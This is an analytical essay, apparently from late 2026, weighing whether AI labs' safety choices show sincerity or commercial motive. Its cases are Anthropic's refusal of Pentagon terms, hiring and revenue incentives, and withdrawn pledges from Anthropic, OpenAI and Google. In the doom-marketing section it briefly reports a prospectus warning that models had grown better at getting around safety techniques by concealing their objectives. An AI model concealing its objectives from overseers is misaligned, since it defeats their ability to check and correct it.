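Press reports mostly attributed the growth to business customers and to Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. In February, Claude Code was earning more than $2.5bn a year, over twice its rate at the start of January. It accounted for at least $1.25bn, or a quarter, of the $5bn that Anthropic had added by then. The share for programming as a whole is higher, because many companies use Claude to write code through other firms' products. Anthropic published no similar breakdown for the growth from $14bn to $30bn, but the number of customers spending over $1m a year doubled to more than 1,000 in the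 same period. Five million new subscribers paying $20 a month would have added $1.2bn a year, less than a tenth of that growth.

New subscribers could still have made up for the $625m that Anthropic could have expected to lose by refusing. At $20 a month, that would take about 2.6 million new subscribers staying for a year. Anthropic had little reason to count on this, because no AI company had ever gained that many customers by turning down the military. It could have foreseen some goodwill, but reaching first place in the App Store was mostly a windfall.

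### OpenAI's deal

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic, according to the Associated Press' *Judge* (2026). It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said the contract still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the independent control of autonomous weapons, mainly by referring to existing laws and Pentagon policies. It would also provide its models only through the cloud, keep its own safety filters running and involve staff with security clearances. In early March, after heavy criticism, OpenAI added wording against the deliberate surveillance of Americans. Altman admitted that the rushed announcement had looked opportunistic.

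Amodei called OpenAI's protections "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked that month. His main objection to the Pentagon's clause also applies to OpenAI's original terms, because a limit based on existing law does not stop agencies from analysing data they can legally buy. But OpenAI's filters could in principle block a forbidden request, while Anthropic's contract relied on the military to keep its word. A sincere lab could reasonably have preferred OpenAI's approach, particularly if it believed that a less careful supplier would otherwise get the work.

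A commercial lab would have been even more likely to sign, since the government had just removed a major competitor. If a sincere lab would have signed with probability 0.5 and a commercial lab with probability 0.85, the likelihood ratio is about 0.6. An observer who started at even odds would then put the probability that OpenAI is sincere at 37%.

If Anthropic had agreed to terms like those in OpenAI's deal, it could probably have kept its Pentagon business and still told the public that it opposed mass surveillance. That option would have appealed to a commercial lab.

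Some in the industry supported Anthropic, even though its loss was also an opportunity for them. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in its support, in their personal capacities. A group of trade associations also filed in support, including ITI, which Anthropic left six months later over chip exports. The associations' members had their own reason to worry, because the government could use the same powers against them.

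### Google and Project Maven

Google had given up a military contract in 2018 at much lower cost. The contract was for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. About 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's involvement, and around a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year.

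Leaked emails suggested that the work was worth about $15m a year at first and might grow to $250m. Even the larger figure was less than 0.2% of that year's revenue at Google's parent company, Alphabet, which was about $137bn. The Pentagon did not threaten to punish Google, and other contractors took over the work.

Google also had an obvious private benefit, because keeping its engineers was worth far more than $15m. If a sincere lab would have withdrawn with probability 0.8 and a commercial lab with probability 0.6, the likelihood ratio is 1.3. (Google also pledged that month not to build AI for weapons, a promise it dropped in 2025.)

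Anthropic had to think about its staff too. Many had joined because of its principles, and some might have left if Amodei had given in. A commercial lab with the same employees would have had some reason to refuse, although the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with far greater losses than Google had faced.

### Police surveillance

Anthropic had angered officials over surveillance before the Pentagon dispute became public. In September 2025, the news site Semafor reported that the company had refused requests from contractors working for federal law-enforcement agencies because its terms prohibited domestic surveillance. The restriction affected agencies such as the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. White House officials complained that Anthropic's terms were vague and suspected the company of enforcing them according to its politics.

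Nobody has published the value of the refused work, which may have been small. But Anthropic did not announce these refusals, and the public learned of them from annoyed officials, so they are hard to explain as publicity. They also make it less likely that Anthropic invented its objection to surveillance for the fight with the Pentagon. However, they came from the same policy, so an observer shouldn't count them as fully separate evidence.

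### Before and after the threat

Until February 24, Anthropic's refusal could have been a bargaining position. The company stood to lose contracts worth about 1.1% of its revenue, and a commercial lab might have hoped to recover that through staff loyalty and a better reputation. If a sincere lab would have held out in these talks with probability 0.8 and a commercial lab with probability 0.5, the likelihood ratio is 1.6. An observer who started at even odds would then put the probability that Anthropic is sincere at 62%.

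Hegseth's ultimatum raised the expected loss to about 4.5% of revenue and added a small chance of ruin. It probably also raised the publicity value of refusing, but a commercial lab could hardly have expected publicity to cover the difference. Suppose a sincere lab that had already refused would refuse again with probability 0.75, and a commercial lab in the same position with probability 0.3. The second refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 2.5, which makes it stronger evidence of sincerity than the first. Together the two refusals have a ratio of 4, which raises the observer's probability that the lab is sincere from 50% to 80%.

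The figure of 0.3 may be too low, because Amodei had made it hard for himself to retreat, which Fearon calls tying hands. In January, he had published an essay calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and on February 12 he discussed the subject with The New York Times. Anthropic could also hope that a court would soon suspend the worst of the penalties, as Lin did. If a commercial lab would have refused the ultimatum half the time, the combined ratio falls to 2.4 and the observer's final probability to 71%.

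Anthropic's persistence after February 27 adds less evidence of sincerity than its earlier refusal, because the government had already imposed the penalties and Anthropic could not be sure that giving in would end them. In court, the government later said it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the terms would not have protected the company. By March, Claude also had many new users who admired the refusal and might have left if Anthropic had reversed it.

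Michael's email of March 4 suggests that a deal was still possible, so the lab risked losing it by holding out. If a sincere lab would have held out at that stage with probability 0.9 and a commercial lab with probability 0.75, the likelihood ratio is 1.2, which raises an observer's estimate that the lab is sincere from 80% to 83%.

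## Private benefits of safety decisions

A lab can foresee many of the rewards for acting safely, and some are large enough to cover the cost. Others are harder to foresee. Anthropic could hardly have planned on reaching first place in the App Store by refusing the Pentagon. In its prospectus, Anthropic wrote that its "safety-focused positioning" may attract enterprises, but also warned that delays could slow it relative to its rivals. So by October 2026, the company expected safety to bring in some revenue and lose some. Neither statement gives an amount or shows what Anthropic expected in earlier years.

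### What business customers reward

A bank that lets an AI agent work on its records wants it to follow instructions and keep secrets. Much of the work that makes a model safer also makes it more reliable in these ways, so the bank will pay for it. PitchBook (2026) estimated in June that businesses supplied 80% of Anthropic's revenue. Sacra estimated Anthropic's annual revenue rate at $80bn for the end of October. At that rate and an 80% business share, a reputation that raised business sales by 1% would bring in $640m a year, or about $280m in gross profit at a 44% margin.

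The benefit could grow over time. PitchBook also estimated that existing customers were spending at least 40% more each year. At that rate, a customer who spends $1m in the first year spends $4.4m over three years. (PitchBook made the estimate during Anthropic's fastest quarter, so it may be too high now.)

It is unclear whether safety raises sales by even 1%, because most of the evidence shows what businesses buy, not why. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites data from Ramp, a corporate card company, in which Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview that month, but Claude Code was also selling very well. The same article suggests that buyers care a lot about price. A consultant described a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month, and one chief executive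 called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential".

Customers also seem to value safety that protects them more than safety that protects other people from them. Many businesses turned down Fable 5 over its data retention rule, which was meant to catch misuse. The Pentagon dispute also worried some buyers, and Nolan reports a warning in the S-1 that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases or ask for extra contractual protection. So when a safeguard makes the product worse for customers in order to protect outsiders, an observer estimating what the lab gave up has little customer benefit to subtract.

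### What researchers reward

Good AI researchers are scarce and can choose where they work, so a lab they admire can hire people its rivals want. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that many of the thousands of people the company has recruited joined because of some responsible practice. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down* (Fore, 2026) reports that he made a similar point at a conference in 2024. Anthropic could therefore foresee this benefit by 2024 at the latest.

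SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers, found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. Fortune (2025) reports a ratio of almost 11 to 1 for DeepMind. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports that 80% of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

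The retention figures are less impressive than the ratios. Anthropic kept only slightly more of its staff than DeepMind, whose parent company never ranked safety above profit. SignalFire's researchers expected some of the movement anyway, because Anthropic was the fashionable start-up and DeepMind had many long-serving staff who were ready for a change. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) adds that small workforces and short histories make retention at the start-ups hard to assess. SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025) found that candidates accepted 88% of offers for technical jobs and 95% of those for sales and marketing jobs. If the safety mission were the main attraction, one might expect engineers to accept more often, although they also have more offers to choose from.

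The two-year figures imply that about 11% of Anthropic's staff left each year, compared with 18% at OpenAI and 12% at DeepMind. For a company of 5,300 people, that is about 400 fewer departures a year than at OpenAI's rate, or 60 fewer than at DeepMind's. If Anthropic's mission explains a quarter of the difference and each departure costs $2m, the mission saves Anthropic roughly $30m to $200m a year. Keeping a few exceptional researchers could be worth far more.

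Money has since become a competing explanation for why people work at Anthropic. The Business Index's *Anthropic Is Now DeepMind’s Top Talent Drain, Data Shows* (2026) reported in August that a quarter of researchers leaving DeepMind, including Jeff Dean, were joining Anthropic. Three months later, Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each, and Fore reports that the average employee's stake was worth more than $40m at that price. People who joined before 2023 could not have counted on such wealth, so their loyalty is better evidence that the mission attracts staff.

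Amodei seems to share the concern. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety and its stock went to zero. Applicants can give the right answer without meaning it, and some pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching. Anthropic's refusal to negotiate pay is a better filter, because candidates who accept may be giving up higher pay elsewhere. TechRepublic reports that Amodei would not match Meta's salary offers.

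Researchers can punish a lab as well as reward it. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers pressing for change from inside the frontier companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The State of AI mentions Coxon, an employee who joined Anthropic in 2026 for its safety reputation and later resigned. He said the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving. A commercial lab that depends on such people has to make some real sacrifices to keep them.

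### Doom marketing

Critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", which Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) defines as hyping its products as so good that they are bad. The accusation is plausible because a warning about what a model can do is also a claim that it is powerful. News organisations repeat the warning for free, and a company that would ignore an advertisement for a better coding tool may notice a model that can break into its servers. The timing can also look suspicious, as in June 2026, when Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided its global peers agreed, days after filing confidentially to go public.

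Outsiders can't easily estimate how much this publicity is worth. But its value depends on what the warning says, so observers can check the accusation against the warning's content. A claim that a model finds flaws in every operating system would impress a buyer. Anthropic also gave investors warnings that make a poor sales pitch. According to Nolan, it told them that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment might decline. The State of AI argues that Anthropic could talk about existential risk for five years with little consequence and that this helped it stand out, whereas a company is legally liable for what it says in a prospectus.

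Warnings can also hurt a lab, because officials who believe a model is dangerous may restrict it, as the US government did with Fable 5 in June. A lab that wanted only publicity would have reason to avoid frightening regulators.

### Accidents, rules and access

Safety measures can save a lab from lawsuits, and no insurer can fully take over that risk. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that the insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The owners would bear the loss. At the February 2026 valuation of $380bn, reducing the chance of a ruinous accident by 0.1 percentage points was worth $380m to them. That is about the middle of the range for the gross profit that Anthropic gave up by withholding Mythos Preview. At the $1.35tn market value that Fore gives after the share sale, the same reduction is worth $1.35bn. As a lab grows more valuable, its owners have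 more reason to pay for safety, even if they care only about money.

This reasoning has a limit, because shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth. If an accident did $10tn of damage, Anthropic's owners would bear at most about 13% of it. A commercial lab will therefore spend too little on preventing the largest disasters, and it gains nothing from planning for one that would leave no one alive to sue. Costly precautions against such disasters are better evidence of sincerity than precautions against ordinary product failures.

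A lab can also benefit from rules that burden its rivals, which is the basis of the regulatory capture charge. A general slowdown would similarly protect whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but points out that he called for a slowdown in September, when Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. However, OpenAI had just gained momentum with GPT-6 Astra, and Karpf notes that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the proposal, though neither would be eager to lock in an Anthropic lead.

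Finally, a lab that restricts a powerful model decides who gets it, and can favour the partners it most wants to keep. This motive only partly fits the decision to restrict Mythos Preview. It would be a more plausible explanation if a lab denied a capability to outside software companies but offered it in its own products without stronger safeguards.

### Thompson's coincidence

Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, predicted in June 2026 that Anthropic would restrict the channel other companies use to build on its models, while selling more products of its own, and would justify the restriction as a safety measure.

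Thompson argues that a lab that sells only a model will struggle to recover its costs, because open-source developers, mainly in China, imitate the best models and give the results away. The lab therefore needs to own the product that people work in, and it needs records of real work to improve that product. He adds that Anthropic's leaders believe that they alone take superintelligence seriously enough to control it. That belief gives them a safety reason to want closer control over products, data and competitors, and such control would also be good for business.

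Thompson does not think Anthropic is faking its concern for safety. He compares it to Apple, which has always presented its self-serving decisions as good for users and has often been right. He also thinks the overlap between Anthropic's safety mission and its business interests helps with hiring, since researchers can build something very powerful and still see themselves as the responsible ones. OpenAI, by contrast, spent years after ChatGPT in internal conflict and lost many people to Anthropic. Thompson respects this alignment of talent, mission and business but also fears it, because people who are convinced of their own good intentions can justify almost anything.

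If Thompson is right, most of Anthropic's safety decisions reveal little about its motives, because it would make the same decisions whether it acted on its beliefs or for profit. But even an honest lab's beliefs should overlap somewhat with its commercial interests, since a lab whose beliefs about safety were ruinous for business would not have stayed at the frontier for long. Beliefs can also shift towards whatever is profitable without anyone noticing, and only a decision in which belief and profit conflict would show whether that has happened.

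Refusing the Pentagon at great expense is evidence against a purely commercial motive, but it does not distinguish concern for safety from a desire for control. A lab that wanted power for its own sake might also have refused, to keep the final say over its models.

### Responsibility, strategy and disguise

Economists have studied the same problem in other industries. In *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy*, David Baron (2001) distinguished three reasons a company might spend money on a good cause: profit, altruism and threats from activists. All three can produce the same spending. Baron also noted that such spending can change a company's competitive position as well as its costs.

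*Individual and Corporate Social Responsibility* (Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, 2010) distinguishes three motives for responsible corporate behavior that can also apply to AI labs. A company may be protecting its long-term profits, as when a lab prevents an accident that would have driven customers away. It may be acting for people willing to give up money for safety, such as researchers who accept lower salaries to work at a careful lab. Or its managers may be spending shareholders' money on causes the managers personally care about.

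Only the last of these requires the lab to be sincere. In the second case the employees are sincere, but the lab itself could care only about profit. An official who only wants to predict the lab's behaviour might not mind this, as long as the employees still care about safety and can afford to leave. It becomes less dependable as more people join the lab for the money.

Anthropic's founders are unusually free to act on their own preferences. The company's prospectus describes a special share that gives 50.1% of the votes on most matters to a company the founders own, though not in electing the directors whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses. Outside shareholders therefore cannot easily force the founders to put profit first, and the founders will find it harder to blame investors if they pass up a safety measure they could afford.

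A safety measure that profits a lab is a pretext if it doesn't actually reduce a risk. Protecting a model's weights from theft benefits the lab but also reduces a risk, because it keeps a dangerous model away from criminals. A commercial lab can adopt either kind of measure, so even one that works well may not reveal the lab's motives.

### Does a benefit cancel the signal?

Under the separation condition, a private benefit makes a safety decision uninformative about a lab's sincerity only if a commercial lab could have foreseen the benefit and it was large enough to cover the decision's cost. Such a decision should not make an observer think the lab is more sincere or less sincere.

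Mills points out that the Pentagon refusal and the restrictions on Mythos may not have reduced Anthropic's revenue overall. That is a good reason to doubt Amodei's claim, quoted by Fore, that the company has "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead". It is a weaker reason to doubt his motives, since Anthropic had to decide before it knew how customers would respond. A lab that refuses a military contract now deserves less credit, because it has seen Claude benefit in the App Store and can expect some of the same goodwill.

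Benefits also differ in what they depend on. The values here are illustrations for Anthropic, using the assumptions above.

| Benefit | What it depends on | Possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Business customers | Reliable products and some trust in the lab | $280m a year for each 1% of business sales |
| Researchers | Belief that the lab is sincere | $30m to $200m a year |
| Publicity | Belief that the model is powerful | Unknown |
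| Rules that burden rivals | Governments adopting them | Varies with the rule |
| Fewer accidents | Safeguards that work | $1.35bn for each 0.1-point cut in the chance of ruin |
| Control over access | A capability that few others can offer | Unknown |

A lab would still get most of these benefits if everyone thought it was cynical. Doom marketing, for example, works on a buyer who believes the model is dangerous, even if the buyer thinks its maker only wants money. Among the benefits in the table, doubts about the lab's sincerity would mainly reduce the one from hiring.

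### When every lab copies

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's aim as a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. To encourage this, Amodei asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. He said in 2024 that after five such messages, the other company "gets really sick of it" and soon has a team doing the same thing.

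Once every lab adopts a practice, it no longer helps candidates choose between them. Suppose a reputation for sincerity is worth $200m a year in hiring if candidates fully believe it, and proportionally less if they have doubts. Candidates start out thinking that half of all labs are sincere. When the sincere labs adopt the practice, candidates assume that any lab without it is commercial. If the practice costs $50m, every commercial lab copies it. Candidates then go back to thinking that a given lab has a 50% chance of being sincere, so the reputation is worth $100m. Every lab still comes out ahead after paying for the practice, and none can drop it without being taken for a commercial lab.

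If the practice costs $150m instead, copying stops earlier, once one in three commercial labs has adopted it. At that point candidates are 75% confident that any lab with the practice is sincere, and the reputation is worth exactly $150m, so further copying would lose money. An expensive practice therefore remains partly informative. A cheap one becomes an entry requirement, though the public can still benefit from it whatever the labs' motives.

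It is hard to tell how much copying has happened. The essay *Two Anthropics* notes that OpenAI's and DeepMind's safety frameworks resemble Anthropic's RSP, but says that large labs may have developed them in parallel under similar regulatory pressure. It also argues that rivals have less incentive to copy Anthropic as it becomes a stronger competitor. That seems doubtful for hiring, because a rival that loses more people to Anthropic has more reason to match whatever attracts them.

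Amodei's recruiting method is slight evidence of sincerity, because he is asking people to give away a hiring advantage that a commercial lab would prefer to keep. But the request requires almost no sacrifice, and it also makes a flattering story.

In *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), Bénabou and Tirole described how rewarding a good deed makes people doubt the motives of those who do it and give them less credit for it. Similarly, a lab's safety decision reveals less about its motives when the market rewards safety more.

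### Telling an investment from a sacrifice

One way to test whether a private benefit explains a safety decision is to ask whether the lab could have gotten the same benefit at lower cost. Anthropic passed up cheaper options both in its dispute with the Pentagon and in its ban on Chinese-owned customers. A commercially motivated lab might still pass up a cheaper option by mistake, or because it saw a benefit that outsiders have missed.

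Secrecy is another useful sign of sincerity, because an act the public never hears about cannot improve a lab's public reputation. Anthropic, for example, did not announce its refusals of police surveillance work. But staff usually know about unannounced acts, so these acts can still help the lab keep its researchers. They can also bring benefits that don't depend on reputation, as the pre-training delay did.

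Since November, outsiders have also been able to watch Anthropic's share price. If the company announces a costly safety decision, the price should fall by roughly what investors expect the company to lose after counting the benefits, which is close to the net cost an observer wants to know. Unlike later revenue, the price reflects expectations at the time. The method has two weaknesses. If a lab announces that a model is too dangerous to sell, investors also learn that the lab can build such a model, which might push the price up. And a $500m loss is less than 0.04% of Anthropic's $1.35tn market value, so only a much larger loss would stand out from ordinary daily movements.

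The most demanding test is whether the lab keeps a safety measure after the private benefit has gone. Press coverage fades within weeks, rivals catch up, and a friendly administration can turn hostile. A lab with only commercial motives would then drop the measure or let it weaken, unless dropping it would cause a scandal. Anthropic kept criticising chip sales to China after Nvidia had agreed to invest in it, when silence would have been more profitable. It did less well with Fable 5's data rule, when it restored zero retention for eligible customers before the replacement was ready.

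## Withdrawn commitments and earlier signals

Fable 5's data rule is one of several safety measures that labs have given up. Between 2023 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each abandoned or loosened at least one published safety promise. A broken promise gives observers reason to trust the lab's next promise less, but it is less clear whether it should change their view of sacrifices the lab had already made.

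### Why a pledge needs a penalty

A pledge constrains a lab only if breaking it carries a penalty. Suppose a lab promises to take a safety measure in response to a danger that has a 50% chance of arising. The measure would cost $500m (C). The promise earns the lab $100m of goodwill (B), and a sincere lab values the safety effect at $350m (V). Let P be the penalty for breaking the promise.

If P, the penalty for breaking the promise, is $50m, a commercial lab makes the promise and plans to break it, because it gains $100m and expects to lose only $25m. A sincere lab also makes the promise, but it breaks it if the danger arises, because keeping it would leave the lab $150m worse off by its own reckoning, while breaking it costs only $50m. An observer therefore can't infer a lab's motives from either the promise or the breach.

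If P is $400m, a commercial lab would still rather break the promise than spend $500m to keep it. But its expected penalty is now $200m, twice the goodwill, so it doesn't make the promise. A sincere lab does, because it would keep its word at an expected net cost of $75m, which the goodwill covers.

A lab faces a penalty for breaking a promise only if somebody notices the breach, and the penalty for breaking a vague promise is small because the lab can deny having broken it.

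### An understanding about the frontier

Anthropic wrote in a March 2023 essay that "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress", which supported the belief that it would never advance the frontier. The writer Gwern Branwen later recalled getting much the same impression from a conversation with Amodei in October 2022.

Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 and said that the largest version, Opus, beat its competitors on most of the common tests. Critics accused the company of breaking a promise not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Its defenders replied that it had never published such a promise, and that a model slightly better than the year-old GPT-4 hardly advanced the frontier.

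The defenders have the better case on the wording. Anthropic had expressed a wish about the pace of progress and set no limit on its own products. But TechCrunch reported in April 2023 that the company's pitch to investors described a future model ten times as capable as the best AI then available. People worried about AI risk and investors could therefore each believe that Anthropic was doing what they wanted.

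The dispute is weak evidence about Anthropic's motives. An unwritten understanding is ideal for a commercial lab, because it attracts idealistic staff and donors and carries almost no penalty, but people can also hear more than a sincere lab said. The dispute is still a good reason to give private assurances little weight. A critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, argues that Anthropic is under strong pressure to appear to share its staff's values, and that nobody knows what it would do when it matters most.

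Amodei now openly defends being in front. In November 2026, he wrote that the "race to the top" works better for the leading company, but admitted that being ahead also speeds up the field.

### The promise to define ASL-4

Anthropic put its next promises in writing in its first RSP, from September 2023, which described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels for later. Anthropic promised to "define ASL-4 evaluations before we first train ASL-3 models". Without this rule, a lab could train an ASL-3 model before deciding how to recognise an ASL-4 model.

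Later versions left the promise out. In March 2025 Anthropic described some abilities that would require more than ASL-3 protection, which partly kept the promise. But nine months after activating ASL-3 in May 2025, it acknowledged that ASL-4 and the levels above it were still "largely undefined". It said that safeguards for models several generations away had been hard to specify. That describes the difficulty fairly, but the 2023 promise was meant to deal with it.

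Outsiders could spot the missing promise only by comparing two long documents. Lovely did so in 2025. Anthropic received some criticism but did not visibly lose customers or staff, so P in the example above was close to zero.

### The promise to pause alone

The strongest part of the original RSP was Anthropic's commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes this commitment.

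Anthropic withdrew that commitment on February 24, 2026. Its revised *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains one set of safeguards that the company plans to adopt whatever its rivals do and a more ambitious set that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the second set, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

Anthropic's recommendations for developers can differ greatly from its commitments for its own models. If a model could help a team of experts make new kinds of biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that its developer be able to argue convincingly that even well-funded attackers are unlikely to steal or misuse it. For its own models, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of request.

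Anthropic gave three reasons for the change:

- Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, but a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished.
- Governments had acted slowly and cared more about competitiveness.
- One company might find the highest safeguards impossible. The research organisation RAND described its top security standard as "currently not possible".

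Anthropic also argued that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

Only the first two reasons rest on things Anthropic learned after 2023. On the third, Anthropic wrote that it had recognised from the start that it would probably be unable to meet some later requirements alone, and had hoped that governments would be helping by then. It therefore made the original promise while doubting that it could keep it without help, so the promise is weaker evidence than it appeared in 2023.

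The promise was also always conditional. The October 2024 version already allowed Anthropic to consider lowering its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without having equivalent safeguards.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some of them now think no lab's safety commitments are worth anything, and many expect Anthropic to make an effort only where doing so would not interfere much with its business.

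One detail in Anthropic's favour is that it withdrew the promise openly when it could have kept it on paper and defined ASL-4 so loosely that it would never have to pause. Anthropic said it had considered doing this, but that it would have undermined the spirit of the policy. A commercial lab would probably have preferred the quieter option. Anthropic also replaced the old promise with new duties, including a public report on its models' risks every three to six months and outside review of those reports in some circumstances. It published one report that August.

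Customers did not punish Anthropic, whose annual revenue rate more than doubled in the next six weeks, but safety researchers may have. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several prominent researchers broke with the company in the months before its share sale. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab, and more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters. Their main complaint was about AI that improves itself, so it is unclear how much of this opposition the withdrawn promise caused.

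Anthropic dropped the promise, which concerned hypothetical future costs, on the same day that Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. Two days later, Amodei refused the ultimatum and risked immediate losses of around 4.5% of revenue.

Anthropic issued four more versions of the RSP by July 8, as many as it issued in the policy's first 29 months. Revisions can tighten or loosen a policy, but it is hard to hold a company to a text that changes every few weeks.

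### OpenAI's three changes

OpenAI made its most measurable safety promise in July 2023, when it set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to use over four years.

The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for computing power. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work into its wider research. That August, after questions from US senators, Altman described the commitment as at least 20% of computing for "safety efforts across the entire company". That version is easier to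 meet, because much of a company's routine testing counts as safety work.

The original promise should also have become easier to keep over time, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's capacity tripled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be less than 1% of the total three years later. If Fortune's account is right, OpenAI failed to keep the promise even at the start, when the team most needed proof that the company meant it.

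OpenAI lost researchers over this breach. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks of leaving, and Sutskever founded a competing company. Few reversals have been penalized so clearly, probably because the people who could best see the breach were also among the hardest to replace.

OpenAI's second change came in January 2024, when it removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policies. The new policies still prohibited harming people or developing weapons. OpenAI said it wanted clearer rules that allowed helpful national-security work, such as a project with the Pentagon's research agency to secure open-source software. Critics replied that a general rule against harm is vaguer than a ban on military use. The news site The Intercept brought the change to public attention. OpenAI later partnered with Anduril, a weapons company, on defences against drones, and in June 2025 it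 won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200m. The reversal therefore brought in business, with no visible penalty.

The third change, in April 2025, was to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to the RSP. OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. OpenAI argued that its own restraint protects fewer people once a similar system is available elsewhere. Critics feared that each lab would use the others' lower standards to excuse its own.

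Anthropic had reserved a similar right six months earlier, so this clause does little to distinguish the two labs. Reserving this right lowers the value of both companies' promises, because the promises are weakest when a rival is neglecting safety. OpenAI has since acted more strictly than the clause requires, shelving GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 despite strong competition.

### Google's weapons pledge

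In June 2018, after the protests over Project Maven, Google published principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. In February 2025, Google deleted the list and instead promised "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, explained the change in a blog post. They cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead and that companies and governments should work together on national security. Human rights groups replied that voluntary limits matter most when competition is fierce, and that human oversight is no substitute for a ban. Hassabis was in an awkward position to defend the change, because DeepMind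 had reportedly insisted on a ban on military use when Google bought it in 2014.

Alphabet's shares fell about 7% the next day, but the company had also just reported disappointing cloud sales and plans for much higher spending. Investors gave little sign of caring about the principles. The promise had helped calm a staff revolt in 2018, but by 2025 it had little value to the company, whose competitors were already working with the military.

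### Four explanations for a reversal

A lab may drop a promise because the promise was never sincere, because the lab has learned something new, because competition makes the promise too hard to keep, or because different people are in charge. These explanations can overlap, but each would leave different evidence.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Insincerity | The lab never budgeted or planned for keeping the promise |
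| Changed evidence | The lab publishes what it learned, and tightens other promises when the evidence points that way |
| Competitive pressure | The lab drops the promise when rivals gain on it, and restores it once they accept the same limit |
| Changed leadership | The people who made the promise lose power first, and then object |

The superalignment case fits two of these explanations. Fortune's account suggests that OpenAI had no settled plan for delivering the promised computing power, which could mean insincerity or just poor organisation. But Sutskever had also voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, and he lost his board seat when Altman returned. OpenAI also dropped its ban on military use after the new board was in place.

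Competition and the prospect of defence contracts explain Google's change. Leadership does not, because Sundar Pichai was chief executive in both 2018 and 2025. Anthropic's founders also stayed in charge throughout, so its reversals must have come from the other three causes.

Competition is the better supported explanation for Anthropic's revision of the RSP. Anthropic gave this explanation itself, and the revised policy includes commitments that apply when it is confident that other relevant developers are taking the same precautions. If those developers took the precautions and Anthropic still refused to, the competitive explanation would fail. Tech Trenches, which is sceptical of the company, reaches a similar view of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describing an honest concern that keeps hitting "the same competitive wall".

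However, competitive pressure does not fully excuse a lab for abandoning a promise. A sincere lab and a commercial lab both give way eventually, but the commercial lab gives way sooner. An observer therefore needs to know how much the lab would have lost by keeping the promise at the point when it gave way. Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause before it had ever had to pause, so nobody outside the company can tell how much it would have given up to keep that promise.

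New evidence is the easiest excuse for a lab to invent when it withdraws a commitment, because labs learn new things all the time. The excuse becomes credible when the lab also changes its mind in ways that go against its commercial interests. Amodei did this in September 2026, when he wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to be worth studying for signs of deception or loss of control. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

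### What a reversal changes

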